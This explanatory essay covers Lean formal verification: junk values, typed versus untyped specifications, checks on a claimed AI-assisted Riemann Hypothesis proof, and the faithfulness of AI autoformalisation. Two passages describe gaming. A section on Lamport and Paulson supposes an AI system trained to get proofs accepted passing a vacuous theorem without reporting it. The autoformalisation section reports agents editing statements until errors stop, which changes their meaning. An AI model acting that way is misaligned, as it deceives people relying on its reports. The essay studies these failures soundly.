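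Leaving a value unspecified also leads to odd theorems, though it seems more honest. In Isabelle/HOL, one can write "the natural number that is less than 0". Paulson points out that this term denotes some natural number, though nobody can determine which, and that it equals the smallest even prime greater than 2. No number fits either description, so the logic assigns both the same arbitrary value. *Opaque junk values for partial functions* (Voss, 2023) suggested hiding Lean's junk values in a similar way, so that nobody could prove equations such as 1 − 2 = 3 − 6 on natural numbers. Gabriel Ebner replied that people could still prove that (a/b)² + 1 is positive when b = 0, since the hidden value would still be a number.

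In untyped set theory, 1/0 need not be a number. Lamport and Paulson leave its value unspecified and remark that it might equal the square root of 2 or the set of real numbers. One can still prove 1/0 = 1/0, because everything equals itself.

Proof arguments make it impossible to write 1/0, because division takes a third argument, a proof that the divisor is not zero. According to Mulligan (2015), in *618*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Agda, another dependently typed proof assistant, tries to find this proof itself, and the user has to supply it only when Agda fails. PVS also rules out 1/0, by requiring the divisor to belong to a subtype of nonzero numbers.

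Early versions of Lean required such proofs too. According to *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025), Lean's users now generally prefer junk values because the proofs made rewriting difficult. For example, the expression 1/(2/3 + 4/5), which Jireh Loreaux uses as a challenge to critics of total division, would need a proof for each of its three divisions. If somebody simplified the denominator to 22/15, the proof for the outer division would still be about the old denominator and would no longer fit.

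The drawbacks of restricted domains do not always rule them out. *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean* (2025) is about infinite games, in which a player's strategy has no value at the opponent's positions. The project restricted the domains of strategies, so Lean automatically kept track of whose turn it was. Reid Barton argued in Voss's thread that Mathlib's policy is wrong in general, because users need to know anyway that their expressions are well defined, and later automation can use a proof contained in the expression. Carneiro disagreed, saying that in his experience attempts to isolate junk values had only caused pain.

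Logics of partial terms change the rules of reasoning so that a term can lack a value. In some of these logics, x = x holds only if x is defined, so 1/0 = 1/0 is not a theorem. The best-known proof assistant of this kind, IMPS, fell out of use before its users had built a large library, according to *Experiences from Exporting Major Proof Assistant Libraries* (2020). Paulson suspects that definedness is seldom a problem in practice, but these logics force users to think about it all the time.

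The rule for undefined terms can change how equality behaves. *The solutions to single-variable polynomials, implemented and verified in Lean* (2022) uses its own definition of the rational numbers, under which every equation with an undefined side is true. Then x/x = 1 holds for every x, including 0. But 1 = 1/0 and 1/0 = 2 also hold, while 1 = 2 is false, so users can no longer chain equations.

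### When total division misleads a reader

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote the best-known defence of total division in 2020. He argues that Lean's division symbol denotes a function that agrees with ordinary division whenever the divisor is not zero. Mathematicians never divide by zero, so they never use the value the function gives there. The condition of a nonzero divisor appears in the theorems that need it instead of in the function.

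Boldt (2025), in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, asked on Lean's forum whether a division by zero could go unnoticed in a long argument, as it does in the well-known trick proofs that 1 = 0. Bhavik Mehta replied that Lean would reject such a proof at some step. For example, one trick starts from 1 × 0 = 2 × 0 and cancels the zeros to get 1 = 2. Lean's cancellation theorem requires a nonzero factor, so the user cannot apply it here. If a theorem's statement does not mention division, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, junk values used in the proof cannot change what the statement means.

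The defence is weaker when division appears in the statement itself. Boldt said that on seeing a/b = 0 he would conclude that a = 0, but in Lean b could be 0 instead. Suppose an engineer writes the safety rule for a lift as load/capacity ≤ 1. In Lean, a lift with a capacity of 0 satisfies this rule whatever its load, because the quotient is 0. Writing the rule as load ≤ capacity avoids the problem. Buzzard's premise that nobody divides by zero is true of mathematicians who choose their own divisors, but a capacity may come from a database with a missing entry. Wayne likewise warns in *divide by zero* that what suits a theorem prover may not suit a programming language.

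Some problems of this kind are harder to spot. Boldt's example was Mathlib's rule for changing variables in an integral, which does not require the integral to exist. Lean assigns the value 0 to an integral that does not exist, so he feared that one side might be 0 for this reason while the integral on the other side existed and equaled 0. Sébastien Gouëzel answered that Mathlib has a companion theorem stating that one integral exists if and only if the other does. Readers who know that theorem can rely on the rule in its usual sense, but they cannot learn this from the rule itself.

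In *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI*, Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026) found that a junk value had weakened a lemma in AutoIP, a Lean library that they maintain and AI agents wrote. The informal lemma says that if a subspace U is finite-dimensional and has a smaller dimension than a subspace V, then V contains a nonzero vector perpendicular to all of U. The agents expressed the condition on dimensions with Mathlib's function `finrank`, which returns 0 for every infinite-dimensional space. When V is infinite-dimensional, the formal condition therefore requires the dimension of U to be less than 0, which is impossible. The formal lemma does not apply to such spaces, although the informal lemma does.

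The lemma still covered finite-dimensional V, so it was not vacuous and the library's tests for vacuous theorems could not have caught the error. The statement also looked like a word-for-word translation. The agents corrected it by using a different function, `rank`, which assigns infinite dimensions to infinite-dimensional spaces.

Clason and colleagues conclude that a reviewer has to know the junk value of every function in a statement. This is hard even for people who study the problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists Lean's junk values as a warning, but wrongly gives the logarithm of every negative number as 0. Mathlib defines log x for negative x as the logarithm of −x, so log(−2) equals log 2. Joseph Myers explained in Voss's thread that several real functions, like this one, take the real part of the corresponding complex function outside their usual domain.

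Junk values can also turn a true claim into a false one. If a textbook says that x/x = 1 without stating the condition x ≠ 0, a literal translation into Lean is false. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) checks formal statements with a prompt that has a separate verdict for claims that are true in ordinary mathematics but false in Lean because of a junk value. *FormalRx* (2026), a classification of translation errors, has a category for truncated operations and notes that truncated subtraction is easy to overlook inside an absolute value.

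The main argument for junk values was that they save people work in writing proofs. Clason and colleagues think this matters much less now that AI agents write the proofs, so they try not to add new junk values to AutoIP. For instance, the Moore–Penrose inverse of an operator T takes a vector y to the smallest of the best approximate solutions of Tx = y. In infinite dimensions, some y have no such solution. AutoIP's first definition returned 0 for those y, and every theorem about the inverse needed a condition excluding them. The inverse is now defined as a function on only those y that have a solution. The change took the agents several hours of computation.

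This seems the better policy for a library in which people read the statements and machines write the proofs. Total functions still help readers somewhat, because a theorem with fewer conditions is shorter and easier to apply. Riccardo Brasca, who helps maintain Mathlib, says that its developers have found every alternative worse in practice, but most of that experience dates from when people wrote the proofs.

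### Equality, coercions and existence

Some familiar words and symbols also mean different things in different type systems. In Lean, two functions are equal if they return equal results for every argument. A fast sorting program and one that tries every rearrangement are therefore equal as functions, and any property proved of one also holds of the other. Running time cannot be a property of these functions, so to prove something about it, the user has to model the steps that the program takes.

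In Lean, one also cannot directly state that the natural number 2 equals the real number 2, because they have different types. The statement needs a coercion, a function that converts one type into the other, which Lean often inserts automatically. The position of the coercion can change the result. The documentation gives the example of a function f that subtracts 1 from an integer. Because f takes an integer, Lean treats 3 and 5 in f(3 − 5) as integers, and the result is −3. If d is first defined as 3 − 5 without a type, Lean treats 3 and 5 as natural numbers, so d is 0 and f(d) is −1.

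"There exists" has a constructive and a classical meaning. A constructive proof that something exists must provide a way to compute it, while a classical proof need only show that its absence would be contradictory. For example, it is true classically that every function f from natural numbers to natural numbers takes its smallest value at some n, since every nonempty set of natural numbers has a least element. But no program can find n for every f, because after any finite number of tries a later value might be smaller.

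According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Mathlib uses the axiom of choice freely, so readers should assume that its theorems have their classical meaning. A theorem that a valid timetable exists is little help to a company that needs a program to find one. The company should ask for a function that returns a timetable, with a proof that the timetable is valid. It should also check that Lean can compile the function, because the axiom of choice lets people define functions that no computer can run.

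### Units of measure

Types can also record units. In the programming language F#, a programmer can declare one quantity in metres and another in seconds. The compiler then works out that dividing the first by the second gives metres per second, and it rejects an attempt to add them. If metres and feet are declared as separate units, it also rejects adding one to the other without a conversion. The compiler does all this without any proofs from the programmer.

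The compiler will still accept a conversion with the wrong factor, as long as the factor's declared unit is feet per metre. It also cannot check whether a sensor that supplies a bare number measures in feet, because the programmer attaches the unit. Many quantities also share a unit. A plane's height above sea level and its height above the ground are both in metres, so a program that confuses them would pass the check. A programmer can prevent this by giving the two heights separate types, but has to think of the distinction first.

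### The case for specifications without types

Lamport, who created the specification language TLA+, thinks specifications may not need types. He wrote a diatribe against types, and the journal's editor proposed publishing it with a rebuttal by Paulson, who created Isabelle. Lamport and Paulson decided to present both sides together in one article.

Lamport and Paulson distinguish specifications from programs. Type checking saves programmers hours of debugging by catching errors before a program runs. People do not run specifications, so this benefit does not automatically carry over to them. But Lamport and Paulson concede that people rarely verified large specifications, and that type checking can find errors in them that would otherwise go unnoticed.

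"Should Your Specification Language Be Typed?" (Lamport and Paulson, 1999) argues that type checking adds little when people write proofs, because anyone reasoning carefully would soon find the same errors. This was more plausible in 1999 than it is now. Suppose a specification contains the hypothesis that an account is an element of 0, where the writer meant an element of the set of accounts. A type checker would reject this at once. In untyped set theory it is a legal formula, but in the usual construction of numbers from sets, 0 is the empty set, so the hypothesis is false. Every theorem that assumes it is vacuous and has a very short proof. A person would probably become suspicious, but an AI system trained to get proofs accepted might not report anything wrong.

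Lamport and Paulson's main complaint is that types forbid reasonable formulas. If A is an array indexed by natural numbers, the formula "if i − j ≥ 0, then A[i − j] = A[i − j]" is obviously true. But the difference of two natural numbers is in general an integer, so a simple type system rejects it as an index. Making subtraction return a natural number would remove the type error, but they call this "a way of pretending the problem doesn't exist". Lean defines subtraction this way, and the bank account example supports their criticism.

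PVS accepts the formula because its type checker can use the condition i − j ≥ 0. But this approach has drawbacks too. A user who wants to split a long formula cannot define "A[i − j] = A[i − j]" separately, because it is not well typed without the condition. Type checking also includes part of the correctness proof. Lamport and Paulson describe a program that adds numbers to a list and removes them, with n recording the list's length. The program may remove the first element whenever n > 0. Proving that it never removes anything from an empty list requires the fact that n always equals the length, so the user has to build that fact into the types of the variables. Lamport and Paulson add that the complexity of PVS's subtyping rules had caused several soundness bugs.

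Untyped set theory can also lead to mistakes. In TLA+ and similar languages, a specification describes each step of a system by a formula that relates a variable's old value n to its new value n′. With numeric types, n′ = n − 1 and n = n′ + 1 are equivalent. Without types they are not. If n is 4, the first formula requires n′ to be 3, but the second also allows n′ to be any non-number v for which v + 1 happens to equal 4, and such a v might exist.

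Types can cause a different mistake here. If n is declared as a natural number, n′ = n − 1 is impossible when n = 0, so the system cannot take that step. Lamport admits he once overlooked this and wrote incorrect proofs for several algorithms. In such a language, a bank balance declared as a natural number would never become negative, because a withdrawal of 8 from 5 could not occur. In Lean, the same withdrawal would go through and set the balance to 0. Neither formula shows this difference, so readers have to know the rules of the language.

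Lamport and Paulson argue that types make proofs easier to automate. To prove that (x + 1) + y = y + (x + 1) for real numbers, a typed system can apply the commutative law directly, because type checking has already established that x + 1 is a real number. An untyped system has to prove this first, and may have to do so many times. Lamport and Paulson expected provers for set theory to improve. AI systems further weaken this argument for types, since they can supply many routine steps without human help.

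In 1999, Lamport and Paulson proposed writing specifications in untyped set theory and adding type annotations that a machine can check. Users could then ignore a type error when they had a good reason, which they cannot do in Lean. Most large proof libraries since then have been built in typed systems, but this does not show that types were responsible for their growth. Lamport and Paulson pointed out that the proof assistants of the time differed more significantly in other ways, such as user interfaces, decision procedures and how easily users could write tactics.

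### Which distinctions matter

Lamport and Paulson disagree with advocates of richer types about how to enforce a distinction, but in every system somebody has to decide which distinctions to make. Whether a balance should be a natural number or an integer depends on whether the bank allows overdrafts. If it does, "the balance is never negative" is the wrong requirement, and a program that satisfies it would refuse legitimate withdrawals.

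A programmer can give cleared and pending deposits separate types, and Lean will reject any program that adds them without a conversion. If the programmer represents both as plain integers, Lean will accept a program that lets customers withdraw money that has not arrived, along with a correct proof that no balance becomes negative. Someone who knows how the bank works has to notice that cleared and pending deposits are different.

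## Whether the theorem proved is the theorem announced

Premise 3 of the inference is that the theorem the checker accepted is the one that was announced. Anyone who reads Lean can confirm this when a proof is a few pages long. It is much harder to confirm for the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge made with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and released on 20 November 2026. That proof has 175,187 files, and a definition in any of them could change the meaning of the theorem in the last one.

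The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For any complex number s with real part greater than 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. There is exactly one way to extend this function to every other complex number except 1 so that it stays differentiable. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every other zero has real part 1/2. If true, the conjecture would limit how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value.

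Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in a four-page note, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He wrote that he believed he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, that the method also resolved "the so-called Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", and that they had formalised the arguments "without assumptions". He published no paper, so the case for the theorem depended on the Lean code.

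### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had explained how to interpret such claims in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He lists four questions to ask about a Lean proof, particularly if an AI system wrote it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

To show how a formal statement can fail to match the intended theorem, Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the weaker statement may have a proof.

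Compiling the code can be difficult too. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for people who announce Lean proofs, says that the build must also include the file with the main theorem. Otherwise the project can compile without errors even though Lean never checked the proof.

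The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered yes to all four questions in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The theorem uses Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and all of them had obtained the same exported proof. Two tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library was the one stated in Mathlib, and several checkers had accepted the proof.

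### How a tool compares two statements

In a large archive, a familiar name can have an unexpected meaning. Lean accepts these lines:

```lean
namespace Archive

def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := True

theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := trivial

end Archive
```

The theorem has the same wording as Alpöge's, but inside the namespace `Archive`, `RiemannHypothesis` refers to the definition just above it, which is `True`. Someone could put the definition and the theorem in separate files, with a hundred thousand files between them. The Lean community warns of a similar trick, in which a user overrides the standard natural numbers and then proves something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

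To rule this out, somebody writes a second, very short file called the challenge. It imports only Mathlib and states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by
  sorry
```

Nothing in Alpöge's archive can affect this file, because the file does not import the archive. Lean then exports the challenge and the full proof as data files, which contain no notation that could be misread. The comparison tool checks whether the theorem's statement is identical in both exports. It also compares every definition that the statement uses, every definition that those use, and so on. A match means that the proved theorem has the same meaning as the one in the challenge, whatever the other files contain.

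Comparator is the standard tool for checking that the theorem proved is the theorem announced. It also checks the axioms and runs one or more kernels on the proof. The verified kernel con-leche has its own implementation of the comparison. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that con-leche matched Alpöge's five main theorems against a challenge file. He also found that the 8,322 Mathlib files behind the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. The comparison alone could miss a change to Mathlib, because the exports of the proof and the challenge file could both contain the same wrong definition.

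The comparison greatly reduces what people have to read. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes, and even the challenge export is 350 megabytes, most of it definitions from Mathlib. A reader who trusts Mathlib needs to understand only the few lines that state the theorem.

### What the checkers reported

Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and posted results on the day of the release. All 175,187 modules, as Lean users call the files, compiled without errors. The five theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Andreas Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, describes the situation a day and a half later:

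| Check | Sutherland, 20 November, 22:05 UTC | Maier, morning of 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, module by module | Accepted all | Accepted all |
| Lean4Lean, module by module | Accepted all | Accepted |
| nanoda, on the export | Accepted | Accepted |
| con-leche, newest version, on the export | Accepted | Accepted |
| con-ron | Bundled version declined | Accepted |
| Official kernel and its "paranoid" version, on the export | Still running | Still running |
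| Comparator, full run | Statements and axioms passed, kernels running | Kernels still running |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 "declined" the proof, meaning that they stopped without accepting or rejecting it, because they did not support one of its inductive types. The bundled version of Lean4Lean could not read the older core library that the proof uses, so Sutherland had to build one that could. That build reached its default step limit on five modules, which passed when he raised the limit.

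The joint statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier reports that this run was still unfinished the next morning. The discrepancy barely affects the evidence, because the official kernel had already accepted every module separately and other kernels had accepted the export. A second build, in a sandbox without network access, had also produced an identical export. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

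Maier also notes that some of the code uses tactics that skip the checks Lean usually runs before a term reaches the kernel. The false proofs of the previous summer relied on getting bad terms to the kernel in this way, so the number and variety of kernels mattered more here than for an ordinary proof. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero".

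### Mathlib's definition, clause by clause

Sutherland's page includes the definition that Alpöge's main theorem refers to. It has five parts, in this order:

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if zeta is zero at s, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not a trivial zero, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. |

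The three middle rows are hypotheses, and the last row is the conclusion. Since `s.re` is a real number, Lean treats `1 / 2` as a real number too, whereas with natural numbers, `1 / 2` would be 0.

The first hypothesis is that s is a zero of the zeta function. The function `riemannZeta` has a long definition, but Mathlib contains proofs that it equals the infinite sum when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only the classical zeta function has both properties, so readers who know these two theorems do not have to study the definition.

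The second hypothesis excludes the trivial zeros. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so −2(n + 1) takes the values −2, −4, −6 and so on. Without it the statement would be false, because −2 is a zero and its real part is not 1/2.

The third hypothesis excludes s = 1, where the classical zeta function has no value and `riemannZeta` has a junk value. Mathlib's construction includes a term 1/(1 − s), which counts as 0 at s = 1. The remaining terms give (γ − log 4π)/2, roughly −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Mathlib states this value in the theorem `riemannZeta_one`.

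This junk value is not zero, so s = 1 already fails the first hypothesis and the clause `s ≠ 1` is redundant. The clause is still useful because it lets people trust the definition without looking up the junk value. If the value were 0 and the clause were missing, the statement would be false, since 1 would be a zero with the wrong real part.

Neither exclusion makes the theorem weaker than Riemann's conjecture, but an exclusion that was too broad would. For example, a further clause that restricted s to imaginary parts between minus and plus one trillion would leave a statement that mathematicians have already proved by computer calculation.

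Another check avoids Mathlib's zeta function. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about divisors: for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than e^γ · n · log log n. For n = 10,000, the divisors add up to 24,211 and the bound is about 39,500. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to derive this inequality, and that the result passed a full Comparator run. Anyone who suspects a mistake in Mathlib's definition of zeta can instead read the inequality, which uses only divisors, logarithms and two constants, but would then have to rely on Robin's theorem to get back to the hypothesis.

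### What "GRH" covers

Alpöge's other four theorems include the analogous statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are sums like the one for zeta but with coefficients that repeat in a fixed pattern, such as 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. They govern how the primes are distributed in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the archive, paraphrases the statement as saying that every zero of such a function with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2.

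Mathematicians often use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for a claim about much larger families of functions, including Dedekind zeta functions and automorphic L-functions. Alpöge's theorems do not cover these. Christopher Hooley's 1967 proof of Emil Artin's conjecture about primes assumes the hypothesis for certain Dedekind zeta functions, so Hooley's result is still conditional. Alpöge wrote that he expected the method to extend further "with more time". The Lean statement is accurate, but someone who hears that "GRH" has a Lean proof might reasonably assume that the proof covers these larger families.

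Mathlib already contained the main statement, `RiemannHypothesis`, while the four extra ones are in the archive's own file, `Statements.lean`. These four are short and use Mathlib's definitions, but the joint statement certifies only the Riemann Hypothesis.

### Statements that are harder to trust

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* claims that the proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs. This leaves out the possibility that the programs correctly verified the wrong statement. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes James Maynard of Oxford on this risk. He was 98 or 99 per cent certain of the proof before the checks were complete, but added that one has to be careful that a Lean verification "is proving the thing that you want it to be proving".

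For the Riemann Hypothesis, this possibility was easy to rule out. The definition is a few lines long and uses concepts already in Mathlib. Other people wrote it before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded it to make the proof easier. Mathlib's maintainers had also checked it. Famous problems are more likely than most to have a checked formal statement before anyone proves them.

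Buzzard describes two cases in which the statement is very long. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not have. Axiom Math has announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists every group of a certain basic kind. Its statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library, and the definitions it depends on take up about 5,600 lines, including those of all 26 exceptional groups. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of these exceptional groups carefully.

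He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly. The proof is good evidence against one type of mistake. If a wrong definition had replaced an exceptional group with something else, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and therefore unprovable. But if a definition had accidentally admitted extra groups, the theorem would be weaker and still provable. A successful proof can't rule this out, so somebody has to read the definitions or prove that each one describes the intended group.

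### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Buzzard says about 45 per cent came with Lean code, although he later counts 290 such papers, which is closer to 40 per cent. Three papers from the release have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. Each paper with Lean code still has to be checked against Buzzard's questions before it can be considered safe. He wrote in November that nobody had yet done this systematically, but that he had no reason to expect any of the tests to fail.

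For about 38 of the 290 papers, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, without restrictions on dimension or other conditions. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls impressive but is not the headline result.

OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published while some of the formalisations were incomplete. Readers who see a paper and a Lean file together may still assume that the file verifies the paper. A comparison tool may not reveal the mistake. If the challenge file and the proof both contain Corollary 5.4, the tool reports a match, because it does not check either against the paper. For Alpöge's proof, other people supplied a challenge based on a definition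 in Mathlib. When whoever made the proof also supplies the challenge, a reader has to compare the challenge with the paper before the match is useful.

### Human understanding and the prize

The main reservations about Alpöge's proof concern how well anyone understands it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he acknowledged releasing a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. Brian Conrad of Stanford, whom Off the Kuff also quotes, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Maynard later said he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

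Alpöge's note mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later called the figure a joke and apologised for the confusion. He also admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and suggested that much of it might be unnecessary. Unnecessary code makes the argument harder to follow but does not make the theorem less certain, because the kernels check every step the theorem depends on. At the time of that report, there was no conventional account of the proof for people to read.

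The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the problem. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the institute described the proof as "found and formally verified" but expected the route to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", though the institute maintains that their principles, correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding, are still valid.

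## How often machine-written formal statements miss the intended meaning

Other people had written and vetted the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis long before Alpöge's proof. Most mathematical claims have no such statement in a library, so somebody has to translate them into Lean. AI systems now do much of this work, which researchers call autoformalisation. Premise 4 of the inference is that the translation has the same meaning as the original. Lean rejects translations with faulty syntax or types, but one that compiles can still have a different meaning.

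### Five kinds of error

In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) use the extreme value theorem to illustrate two errors. The theorem is that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints.

The translator may omit a hypothesis. For example, a textbook may say that a continuous real-valued function on a compact set attains a maximum. This is false for the empty set, which is compact. Readers assume the set is nonempty, but a Lean version must include that condition, so a word-for-word translation is false.

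The translator may also change the order of the quantifiers. The theorem's conclusion is that there is a point x in the set K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. If "for every y" comes first, x can depend on y, and one can simply choose x = y:

```lean
theorem evt_swapped {K : Set ℝ} {f : ℝ → ℝ} :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x :=
  fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_rfl⟩
```

This version leaves out compactness and continuity because the proof doesn't need them. It holds for every function on every set, including functions that have no maximum.

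Contradictory hypotheses make a theorem vacuous. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* gives an example from CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems, about an infinite word that repeats with minimal period N. An early Lean version expressed "minimal" by requiring that no natural number smaller than N be a period. But 0 always counts as a period in Lean, since shifting a word by zero letters leaves it unchanged. Because N is positive, no word satisfies the hypotheses. The statement has since been corrected in CombiBench.

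A formal statement with a weakened conclusion covers only part of the original claim. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and for the cases where equality occurs. Several widely used Lean versions contain only the inequality.

Finally, the translator may pick a library definition that only resembles the intended one. In a textbook, an infinite series converges if its partial sums, taken in the given order, approach a limit. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges in this sense. Mathlib's `HasSum` requires the sum to be the same in whatever order the terms are added, which is not true of this series. A theorem about convergent series that uses `HasSum` as its hypothesis therefore excludes some of the series it should cover. In an experiment reported in *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and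 colleagues, 2026), an AI system made this mistake, and two of the three people who reviewed its translation missed it.

### Translations that compile and translations that are right

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a translation that compiles is also faithful. They took 227 statements from four open textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis, and had AI systems translate them into Lean without proving them. A statement can have several correct translations, so they did not grade by comparison with a model answer. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Here are five of the systems:

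| System | Compiled | Accepted | Accepted, as a share of those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald, a specialised translator | 21.6% | 10.1% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 87% |

For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

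The GPT-5.2 agent can look up names in Mathlib, ask Herald for a draft, and compile its attempts to get Lean's error messages. The error messages helped most, but they also led to many unfaithful translations. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 only the error messages, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number accepted rose from 45 to 127. The number that compiled but failed the criterion therefore rose from 9 to 76. An agent that keeps editing until the errors stop can change what the statement means. A long run is a warning sign. Among agents with access to error messages, the judges accepted 83 per cent of translations that took one or two steps and 11.5 per cent of those that took 19 or more.

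Zhang and colleagues then had people check the judges' verdicts. One expert reviewed 70 of the agent's accepted translations and agreed that 67 were faithful. Three blinded reviewers, two of whom co-wrote the study, examined all 67 translations that had compiled but failed the criterion. By majority vote, they found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful.

These audits allow a rough correction of the agent's score. If the expert's error rate holds for all 131 accepted translations, about 125 were faithful. Adding the 13 that the judges wrongly rejected gives 138, or 70 per cent of the 198 that compiled, so about three in ten were wrong.

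The same three reviewers also assessed translations by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, for a random sample of 60 of the statements. One translation was missing, and the automatic criterion agreed with the majority of reviewers on 54 of the other 59.

### How far to trust a model judge

Human reviewers are an imperfect standard, which limits what agreement of about 90 per cent with them can show. On translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, any two reviewers agreed only 70 to 75 per cent of the time. One disputed item was the claim that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The textbook implicitly assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but the translation omitted this condition. Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as the junk value 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies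 the translation's hypotheses but lacks the identity. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, GPT-5.2 gave it 6, and Gemini gave it 10.

Using two models as judges instead of one made little difference. Across all systems and agent variants, Gemini also accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. This could mean that nearly all of them were right, or that the two models miss the same mistakes. Both accepted the faulty `HasSum` translation, and only a later check in Lean exposed the fault.

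The share of a judge's rejections that are correct depends on how often the translator makes mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10 per cent of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of unfaithful ones. If 300 out of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, the judge rejects 270 of those and 70 faithful ones, so 79 per cent of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of those and 99 faithful ones, so 8 per cent of its rejections are correct.

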